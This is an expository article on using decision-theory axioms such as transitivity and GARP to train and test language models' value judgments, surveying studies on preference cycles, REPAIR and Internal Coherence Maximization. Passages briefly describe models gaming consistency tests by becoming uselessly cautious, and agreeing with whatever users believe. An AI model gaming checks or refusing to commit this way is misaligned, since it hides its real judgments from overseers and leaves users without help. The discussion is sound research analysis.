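# Rationality axioms as training constraints for value judgments, and when humans rightly break them

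## What the axioms say and what a violation can mean

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together, whatever the agent wants. Its axioms are the conditions for that fit. For example, someone who ranks A above B and B above C should also rank A above C. Economists and philosophers developed these axioms with people in mind. Researchers now test language models against them too, and some propose training models to comply, since a model's own answers show whether it does. The proposal extends to value judgments, which rank one option as better, worse, more wrong or more worth choosing than another. This raises an older dispute over whether even a thoughtful person would always satisfy the axioms.

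Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven language models questions from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which the respondent chooses which of two people or groups a runaway car will hit. They showed each model every possible pair of 50 characters, in both orders and in four wordings, and sampled its answers repeatedly. One model, OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-20b, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

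These answers form a cycle of strict preferences, so no ranking of the three people is consistent with all three answers. Training could remove the cycle by reversing any one answer, but each reversal would put a different person first in line to die, and the cycle itself gives no reason to choose one reversal over another. Some cycles may also not need to be removed.

### The four axioms

The basic relation in decision theory is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that A is at least as good as B according to the agent. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B, when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

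Two of the four classical axioms concern gambles. The notation pA + (1−p)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The holiday destinations in the examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), where a hypothetical traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A traveller who finds Bangkok neither better than Amsterdam, nor worse, nor equally good violates it.
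- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good, to the traveller, as Bangkok for certain.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

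Continuity seems like a technicality, but it becomes contentious when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many people would deny that any chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, as the encyclopedia entry points out. The axiom is also hard to test. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. If a tester tries many values of p without finding the point of indifference, it may still lie at a value the tester skipped.

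In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what the four axioms amount to together. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the gambles over them. An agent's preferences among those gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, an assignment of numbers to outcomes, such that the agent always weakly prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble L that yields outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

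EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The traveller's preferences determine the utilities once we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff, which describe the same preferences. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative distances between utilities stay the same.

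An "if and only if" result of this kind is called a representation theorem. A simpler one applies to cases without gambles. For a finite set of options, some assignment of numbers reproduces the agent's ranking if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. No assignment fits gpt-oss-20b's three answers, because the athlete's number would have to be higher than the executive's, the executive's higher than the old woman's, and the old woman's higher than the athlete's.

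Neither theorem restricts what the agent values. An agent that always prefers more suffering to less can satisfy all four axioms. Coherence here means that a set of judgments agree with one another under stated axioms, whatever their content. Andrews states explicitly that a fully coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

### Symmetry

"Symmetry" can mean several different requirements and is not one of the four axioms, though discussions of consistency in models often list it with them.

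Strict preference is asymmetric, meaning that if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A. Indifference is symmetric, so if A ∼ B, then B ∼ A. Both properties follow from the definitions of the two relations in terms of weak preference, so an agent that seems to violate them has given two answers that no single preference could produce.

The other demand, which "symmetry" refers to from here on, is that a judgment stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order or wording of the options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not cover this, because they apply to options and not to descriptions of options. Anyone testing a language model has to deal with it, since the model receives only descriptions. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two short situations was morally worse, presenting every pair in both orders and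 grouping the pairs by severity. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, swapping the order alone changed the model's ranking of moral principles or changed which judgments broke transitivity.

The two demands are connected in practice. A model that always picks the situation presented first will choose A over B when A comes first and B over A when B does, and a tester who ignores the order will record a breach of asymmetry. Andrews would count such cases against the model, on the grounds that conflicting answers to two phrasings of the same formal problem are a violation like any other.

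### Why researchers want a signal without labels

Developers usually teach a model about values through human comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. The developer uses many such marks to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a single score. The fit usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a rater picks response i over response j with probability e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ), where θ is the score. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A common variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

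Giving each response a single score already imposes a ranking. Suppose raters pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70 per cent of the time. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, so the cycle disappears from the training signal.

The method also depends on people who can tell which response is better. On a hard moral question, such people may be few or may disagree, and irrelevant factors can change their ratings. Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which the order of scenarios and the choice of words shifted human moral judgments. Researchers can check a model against an axiom without human raters by generating thousands of choice problems, giving them to the model and looking for conflicts among its answers. With human subjects, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Andrews suggests that this large number may be an advantage with a model, which can answer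 many questions at little cost.

Coherence training rewards a model for judgments that agree with one another, for instance through a penalty that grows with the violations. It doesn't need labels that mark which judgments are right. Part of its appeal is that language models can become more accurate without external supervision, which is the starting point of *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026). In that paper, however, "coherence" means the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a set of answers, not obedience to the axioms of choice. On its account, the pretrained model already contains the useful information, and the unsupervised step draws it out. Andrews proposes axiom-based penalties to supplement human feedback, not replace it.

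### Noise, mistake or considered exception

Wasson and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that advises on military targets. Striking target A would make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tank, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and gives a morally respectable reason each time. This cycle can be read in at least three ways.

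The cycle may be noise. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and then draws one, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. People's answers also vary when they face a question twice. If the model rates the targets nearly alike, a few draws can form a cycle even when the model has no cyclic preference, and Wasson and colleagues stress that variability alone does not show irrationality. Such a cycle would normally fade with more draws. The gpt-oss-20b pattern is harder to explain as noise. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking plus random error could explain their models' answers, and rejected that explanation for nearly every combination of model and task. They propose instead that the answers mix several rankings, each free of cycles.

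A cycle may instead be a mistake, a stable pattern that the agent would withdraw on seeing what was wrong with it. The clearest examples come from factual questions. Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two US cities has more people. Populations can be ranked from largest to smallest, so a cycle among cities must contain an error. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have no consistent ranking for Denver, the nineteenth largest city. Some of the rankings that the researchers inferred from its answers put Denver third, and the dominant one put it forty-first. Its answers about trios of cities that included Denver broke a probabilistic version of transitivity 13.8 per cent of the time, against an average of 5.7 per cent. A moral judgment can go wrong in a similar way, as when an adviser forgets that the tank has a crew.

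The remaining possibility is a considered exception, a violation that the person still endorses after recognizing it and considering the arguments against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) mentions someone who cannot say whether she prefers the death of two particular acquaintances or that of one particular friend. If she also does not regard the two as equally bad, she violates completeness. She might understand this and the argument for completeness, and still reply that any ranking she gave would be made up.

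The right response to noise is to take more samples, and the right response to a mistake is to correct it. If there are any good considered exceptions, those judgments should be left alone. A program that computes a penalty from the answers can't distinguish these cases, because all three can produce the same answers.

A drop in violations doesn't necessarily mean that a model is making fewer mistakes. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models on all four axioms and found that those that write out their reasoning before answering comply more often. These models may be making fewer slips, but they also tended to pick whichever option had the highest expected value. That rule satisfies the axioms automatically, so some of the improvement may come from applying a formula.

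### Betterness, preference and choice

An axiom can also hold for one of betterness, preference and choice but fail for another. Betterness is a relation between options that does not depend on any particular agent's view of them. A preference is an agent's own comparative evaluation. A choice is an action. People often use the word "preference" for all three.

If an agent must pick something, its choices satisfy completeness almost trivially, whether or not any judgment lies behind them. Most tests of models force a choice in this way. Wasson and colleagues told their models to respond with only a number, and they did. Gemini occasionally gave some probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074 per cent. Chawla and colleagues also forced a choice between two options, but they report that in difficult ethical cases models often refuse to choose or state that they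 are picking at random. They added a term to their formula for answers that amount to a coin toss. A full table of answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has a view on every pair of options.

Choices can also break a rule even when the preferences behind them don't change. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes Erna, a dinner guest who may have the last piece of fruit in the bowl, an apple, or nothing. She politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices violate a standard condition that removing an option she would not have picked should not affect her choice, though she may like apples just as much in both cases.

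The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". If so, A cannot be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A person's preferences might still form such a circle, but they would then fail to match what is better. Larry Temkin disputes that betterness must be transitive, arguing that different considerations can matter in different comparisons.

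The gap between choice and preference is wider still for language models, because a tester of this kind observes only their answers. Some philosophers hold that a machine's choices can fit a preference ordering even if the machine lacks the mental states that preferences consist in. Chawla and colleagues leave that question aside and use "preferences" to mean only that a model's behaviour looks as if one or more orderings had produced it.

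## Turning an axiom into a training signal

Andrews proposes turning an axiom into a training signal through a penalty that a program computes from the model's answers to a batch of choice problems. The penalty is zero when the answers fit the axioms and grows as the answers move further from them. A developer can report the penalty as a test score or train the model to lower it. The model keeps one role throughout a batch, such as a weather forecaster or a shopper, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

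Most tests of rationality check a few properties chosen by the tester. The "if and only if" in a representation theorem allows a complete test, because a single violation of its axioms rules out every utility function, and if there are no violations, some utility function fits all the answers. This holds only for the answers collected so far, and the next one may still violate an axiom.

The simplest case concerns probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. If it treats these numbers as fair prices, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It has then spent $1.20 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are safe from Dutch books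 if and only if some probability measure fits them all. Andrews uses the largest sure loss per dollar staked as the penalty. Here it is 10 cents, because the two one-dollar tickets lose 20 cents between them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) return to this kind of test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a bounded version as a training objective.

### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

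For preferences, Andrews draws on economic research that infers what people want from what they buy at different prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this research from Paul Samuelson's 1938 work to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem. A choice within a budget is more informative than a choice between two options because the buyer passes up everything else the money could have bought.

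Suppose a model advises a donor on dividing $10,000 between two causes. Helping one family costs $2,000 through the first cause and $1,000 through the second, so the prices are (2, 1) in thousands of dollars. The model recommends helping four families through the first cause and two through the second, or (4, 2). Later the prices change to (1, 2), and the model recommends (2, 4).

| Situation | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) |
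|---|---|---|
| Prices (2, 1), model picks (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Prices (1, 2), model picks (2, 4) | 8 | 10 |

Both times, the bundle the model rejected would have left $2,000 to help more families. If more help is always better, the first choice implies that (4, 2) is strictly better than (2, 4), and the second choice implies the reverse.

The general test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), uses the same reasoning. The cost of bundle x at prices p is p·x. If the model picks bundle xₜ at prices pₜ, then xₜ is "directly revealed preferred" to any bundle xₛ it could have afforded instead, that is, if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. It is "revealed preferred" to xₛ if a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. GARP requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then xₜ cost at least as much as xₛ when the model picked xₛ. The chains matter because, with three or more causes, a model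 can pass every check on pairs of choices and still contradict itself over a longer series.

Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with each good would produce all of them. Both conditions hold exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of choices,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

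Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle chosen in situation t, and λₜ is roughly the utility an extra unit of money would have added there. For the donor's adviser, the two inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function fits the two recommendations.

GARP either holds or fails, so a model that became slightly more consistent would get no credit. Andrews therefore uses the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat introduced in 1973. It shrinks each budget by a factor e, so that xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e(pₜ·xₜ). The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the rejected bundle always cost 8 out of a budget of 10. When e is above 0.8, the two comparisons contradict each other. At 0.8, the rejected bundle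 costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither choice shows a strict preference and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) interprets such a shortfall as the share of wealth that the agent must give up to count as rational.

Training can bring this penalty to zero in very different ways. The model can satisfy GARP by changing its first recommendation to (3, 4) or its second to (4, 3), while keeping the other. The first change makes it favour the second cause at both sets of prices, and the second makes it favour the first cause. It could also learn to split the money equally whatever the causes are. That rule maximizes a standard utility function, so the penalty would be zero even if one cause were worthless.

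The original pair of recommendations may not be a mistake, either. The model recommended giving more help through whichever cause was more expensive. If it treated a high cost per family as a sign that the families were harder to reach and in greater need, the two situations differ in more than price, and a thoughtful donor might agree with both recommendations. GARP assumes that prices limit what the agent can buy but don't affect how good the purchases are.

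The index can also miss violations of GARP. Suppose a model picks the bundle (3, 1) at prices (3, 1), where (3, 1) and (2, 4) both cost 10, and picks (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), where (2, 4) costs 10 and (3, 1) costs only 5. These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the first comparison, so the index is 1 and the penalty is zero. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the program draws prices at random from a continuous range, the model always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on the current prices and income. Indices based on money pumps avoid the problem, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes them awkward to train on.

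Researchers also disagree about what the size of the index means. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, warns that it has become the standard measure of irrational behaviour although few of its users seem aware of its drawbacks. One difficulty is that waste is measured against output, which can be observed for a factory but not for a consumer. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) replies that cost inefficiency makes just as much sense for consumers. The dispute matters more for training than for a pass-or-fail test, because the size of the penalty determines how strongly training discourages each violation.

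A good score can also reflect an easy test. If prices stay fixed and only the budget grows, a model that spends everything cannot violate GARP. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 in each of four domains. But each problem had only two goods, and there were few budgets.

Andrews's third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget among claims that each pay out in one possible state of the world, such as rain or drought. A 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one concave utility function would explain every choice. As with GARP, Andrews relaxes this condition by degrees to get a penalty. The condition is strict, and Andrews notes that weaker axioms would allow a preference for known over unknown risks.

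### What training does to a cycle

A penalty doesn't settle how to change the model. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out a general programme for this. They argue that many faults of language models, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, are invisible in any single answer and appear only when one compares answers to related questions. They define a consistency function φ, which might be 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't. Write L(θ) for the ordinary training objective, where θ stands for the model's parameters, and E[φ] for the average of φ over the model's answers. Developers can then combine the two in three ways:

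- A hard constraint maximizes L(θ) subject to E[φ] = 0, so only fully consistent models qualify.
- A soft penalty maximizes L(θ) + λE[φ], where the developer chooses λ to set how much consistency counts.
- Posterior regularization maximizes L(θ) − min KL(q‖p), where p is the model's distribution over answers and q ranges over the distributions that satisfy the constraint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, so this method pulls the model towards the nearest consistent version of itself.

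To see what these methods do to a cycle, suppose a model compares three options. It judges A better than B with probability 0.9, B better than C with probability 0.8, and C better than A with probability 0.6. If the three answers are independent, the most likely set of answers is a cycle, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. The opposite cycle has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008. The remaining 0.56 is spread across six rankings, and discarding the cycles means dividing each ranking's probability by 0.56.

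| Ranking, best first | With cycles allowed | With cycles discarded |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.288 | 0.51 |
| C, A, B | 0.108 | 0.19 |
| A, C, B | 0.072 | 0.13 |
| B, C, A | 0.048 | 0.09 |
| B, A, C | 0.032 | 0.06 |
| C, B, A | 0.012 | 0.02 |

*Conditional independence relations and log-linear models for random permutations* (2007) credits Babington Smith with the old statistical idea of building a ranking from independent paired comparisons. The third column is the cycle-free distribution closest to the original, so it is also the target of posterior regularization.

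The model initially gave C over A a probability of 0.6. After the cycles are removed, it gives A over C a probability of 0.7. The probability of A over B falls from 0.9 to 0.84, and that of B over C falls from 0.8 to 0.66. A soft penalty on the probability of a cycle moves all three judgments in the same directions. If training adjusts the log-odds of each answer, the penalty at first moves the judgment between A and C about twice as fast as the one between B and C, and nearly five times as fast as the one between A and B.

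So training changes the least confident judgment, whether or not it is the wrong one. The model may be sure that A is better than B only because its training data repeated a popular prejudice many times, while its hesitant preference for C over A was sound. Training for transitivity would then keep the prejudice and reverse the sound judgment. Ignoring confidence doesn't help identify the wrong judgment either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures inconsistency by the fewest judgments that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Here that number is one, and changing any of the three judgments would be enough.

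Developers have used all three of these methods in some form. Hard constraints are difficult to impose by ordinary training, so developers mostly apply them when the model answers, by discarding samples that break the rule. They apply soft penalties through reinforcement learning, with consistency as part of the reward. The most common form of posterior regularization is a single round of self-training, in which the model produces answers, a filter keeps the consistent ones, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. Internal Coherence Maximization, which researchers have tried on value judgments, likewise trains a model on labels selected for how well they fit together. Pres and colleagues also suggest repeating the round many times, and hope that training on some kinds of consistency will carry over to others, much as instruction training does, but both ideas are still proposals.

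They acknowledge that a model can pass a consistency test by giving useless answers, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They therefore want consistency training to run alongside helpfulness training, or to follow it with limits on how far the model may drift. They leave open when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

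### REPAIR

An early attempt to train for transitivity started from human comparisons. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, first measured three properties in the models of the time:

- Transitivity is the share of randomly drawn sets of K items in which the model's judgments contain no cycle.
- Commutativity, their term for symmetry between orders, is the share of pairs for which the judgment survives swapping the two items.
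- Negation invariance is the share of comparisons in which the model gives opposite answers to "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?"

The transitivity score depends heavily on K, the number of items compared. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would avoid a cycle 75 per cent of the time with three items, but only about 12 per cent of the time with five. Position bias can also produce a high score. If the tester asks about each pair once, presenting the items in the order of a fixed list, a model that always picks the first item will reproduce the list and score 100 per cent. This may partly explain why Mistral-7B scored 95.1 per cent for transitivity over five items when comparing summaries, but only 59.9 per cent for commutativity.

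Writing out the reasoning first often made these models less transitive. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 91.0 to 65.0 per cent on the same task. Liu and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning applied different standards to different pairs. Tak and colleagues later found the opposite tendency in newer models, so the result may reflect the models of 2024 more than reasoning in general.

Liu and colleagues' training method, REPAIR, turns inconsistent comparisons into a ranking, then trains the model on comparisons taken from that ranking. It ranks items by their wins minus their losses, divided by the number of comparisons each took part in. Liu and colleagues tried this on 14,800 human comparisons of summaries. The data were already 98.4 per cent transitive, so they flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6 per cent. REPAIR produced 30,900 comparisons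 without conflicts, and adding the "Which is worse?" versions doubled that number. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each set and tested it on 200 new cases.

| Training data | Agreement with humans | Transitivity (five items) | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Flipped labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
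| REPAIR with negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Training on the task, even with the flipped labels, produced most of the gain in transitivity and commutativity. REPAIR added 3.5 points of transitivity but didn't improve agreement with human raters. Negation invariance improved only when the training data included negated questions, which suggests that improving one kind of consistency doesn't automatically improve another. The size of REPAIR's contribution is uncertain. In a second comparison, with equal amounts of data, REPAIR raised commutativity to 88.9, from 79.6 for the model trained on flipped labels, while agreement with humans fell from 71.3 to 69.1.

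REPAIR handles a cycle differently from the calculation above. Three items in a cycle, with no other comparisons, each have one win and one loss, so they tie, as they would under a reward model's scores. Treating them as tied is a sensible response to noise. Much of the inconsistency in this experiment was noise that Liu and colleagues had added themselves, so they had no reason to ask whether any of the cycles should be kept.

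Later work rewards consistency directly. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a model to grade other models' answers. The last stage of training uses reinforcement learning to reward judgments that stay stable when the evaluation setting changes, for example from scoring answers one at a time to comparing them in pairs.

### Training on what rational agents would do

Andrews proposes the penalties but does not train a model on them. Other researchers have trained models to give coherent probabilities, usually with examples or partial checks instead of a complete penalty. Some go further and train models on the choices of ideal agents.

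In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) object to penalizing violations directly because the developer has to choose the penalty's weight, the extra term may disturb training in unexpected ways, and there is evidence that the efficiency index is sensitive to how the experimenter designs the test. Instead, they put the axiom into the training data. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers whose choices satisfy GARP and fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model, on their purchases. The fine-tuned model then predicted the choices of 154 real people in an experiment with three goods. Its error was 31 per cent lower than the original model's for the next choice, and 17 to 18 per cent lower over longer periods.

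Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so training on perfectly consistent examples can help predict the choices of people who are not perfectly consistent. But Aguiar and Kashaev did not test training on artificial consumers who violate GARP, so some of the improvement may come from training on examples of budget choices, whether or not they satisfy GARP. Better predictions of other people's choices also do not show that a model's own judgments have become more coherent.

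Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested coherence training more directly in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They gave six small models decisions such as whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, offering support has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. They first asked each model for its probability without mentioning any costs, then trained it to keep that probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. The training never used the real outcomes, so it rewarded actions that matched the model's stated probability, whether or not that probability was accurate.

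Before training, every model's short answers contradicted its own stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions. Training reduced these errors for all six models. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, such as from finance to medicine, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole type of presentation, the models trained on short answers still erred in 16 to 43 per cent of cases. Three of the models trained to write out the calculation did worse on such cases than they had before training when asked to reason step by step. They seem to have learned the procedure partly as a set of familiar formats.

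Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from some problems and trained the models to reply that there was not enough information to decide. Five of the six learned to identify what was missing, if anything, at least 93 per cent of the time. So training for coherence need not force a model to answer every question. But when the prompt gave both costs, a correct action followed by arithmetic, whereas a model asked whether a broken promise is worse than a small injury has to judge for itself how bad each one is.

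## What coherence training has done to value judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a way to train models without labels on value judgments that no calculation can settle. On several tests, ICM does about as well as training on human labels, and other researchers have since applied it to moral questions. But it uses only one very weak axiom of preference, so most of what the model learns to value has to come from elsewhere.

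### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The developer supplies a list of unlabeled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The developer then searches for a set of True and False labels with a high score and fine-tunes the model on them.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each claim, the program shows the model all the other claims with their current labels, and records how probable the model finds the current label of this one. If xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ its label and D the whole labelled set, the total is

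P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the rest of D)

A set of labels does well if the model can infer each label from the others, as it can when they all follow one rule that it understands. Unfortunately, labelling every claim True also does well, because that pattern is so easy to continue. The score therefore subtracts I(D), a count of the contradictions among the labels:

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

The number α sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues started it at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30, because a high value can make the search reject too many labels.

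For preferences, the only contradiction that counts is labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as True. Ruling this out enforces the asymmetry of strict preference. Transitivity plays no part, and could not have in the main preference test, because it relates three options and each request came with only two responses.

The rule Wen and colleagues use is stricter than the asymmetry axiom, which lets both claims in a pair be False, as they would be if the two responses were equally good or impossible to rank. They illustrate the score with four claims, which say that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Asymmetry permits nine of the 16 possible labellings. Their rule requires exactly one True claim in each pair, which leaves four labellings and excludes ties. One of the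 four favours honesty and correct code, and another favours lying and cheating. The axiom doesn't distinguish between these two, but the model's existing concept of "harmless" makes the first more probable.

Checking every labelling of a realistic dataset would take far too long, so the search builds one gradually, usually starting from about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. Early in the search, it can therefore accept a temporary fall in U to escape a bad start. It can also relabel claims it has already labelled.

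### Helpfulness, harmlessness and poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues tested preference judgments on Alpaca, a dataset that pairs each request with two responses, the better being the more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on labels from different sources and measured how often it agreed with the majority of four human raters. Before fine-tuning, the model did no better than chance. It agreed 68.0 per cent of the time after training on ICM's labels, 65.5 per cent on human labels and 65.2 per cent on GPT-4o's labels.

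ICM's lead over human labels is small, and the comparison favours ICM because each human training label came from one rater, while each test label came from a vote among four. A model that has learned typical opinions from its training text may well predict that vote better than one rater's labels do. The result is good evidence that ICM can recover common human judgments, but it doesn't show that ICM improves on them.

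Wen and colleagues then trained a full assistant. They used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train the assistant. They compared this assistant with one trained in the same way from Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The reward model of a stronger system, Claude 4 Opus, gave the two assistants about the same score on average, with the ICM version ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code.

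When Wen and colleagues tested the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. The difference came largely from two hard test sets, on which most of the reward models scored near chance but the one trained on human labels reached 66 per cent. People also still had to choose the standard for judging responses, which was how helpful, harmless and honest they were.

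Wen and colleagues also built a case in which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentions it. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. The imagined reader's taste is coherent, since it satisfies asymmetry and a single word predicts every label. But the pretrained model doesn't associate the sun with the quality of a poem, so nothing steered the search toward that rule. ICM would presumably also miss a carefully thought-out moral view that is rare in the training text.

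### Moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral questions. They used four pretrained models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8B and 70B), Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B. Their questions came from three collections:

- Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. They sampled 2,024.
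- ETHICS contains short scenarios grouped by moral framework. They sampled 1,024 each for commonsense morality, deontology (here, whether an excuse for not meeting an obligation is reasonable), justice and utilitarianism.
- A test based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights combines 38 statements about rights with 213 groups of people, for 8,094 claims in all.

On Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels.

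Accuracy gains on ETHICS varied by framework. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent on commonsense morality and from about 58 to 80 per cent on deontology and justice, but only from 52 to 60 per cent on utilitarianism. Mistral-7B's rose from 67 to 96 per cent on commonsense morality and from 49 to 60 per cent on utilitarianism. The larger Llama model's rose from 76 to 82 per cent on utilitarianism.

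ICM did worst on the utilitarian task, which asks which of two experiences is more pleasant. The other three tasks ask whether a single claim is true, so this is the only one that directly compares two options, and the one where the axiom of asymmetry most plainly applies. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of weighing consequences across people. That seems doubtful for their printed example, in which a little brother either giggles through a game of hide-and-seek or tires himself out and naps without whining. The two afternoons may be close in value, and requiring exactly one of the two claims to be true doesn't help a model detect a small difference.

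On the human rights test, the pretrained models gave biased answers to 11.97 per cent of the claims and the chat versions to 9.85 per cent. With ICM, the figure was 4.1 per cent. Errors fell by more than 60 per cent for categories such as race and socioeconomic status, and fell least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

This fall is hard to interpret because the test counts any denial of a right as bias, even though many of the claims describe the present world. For example, a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own, may be describing their situation rather than expressing a prejudice. All the models made far fewer errors when the claim said that people "should have" the right. A model could also get a perfect score by affirming every right and denying every abuse, whoever the claim was about. Mutual predictability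 favours simple patterns like this, though this one happens to be good.

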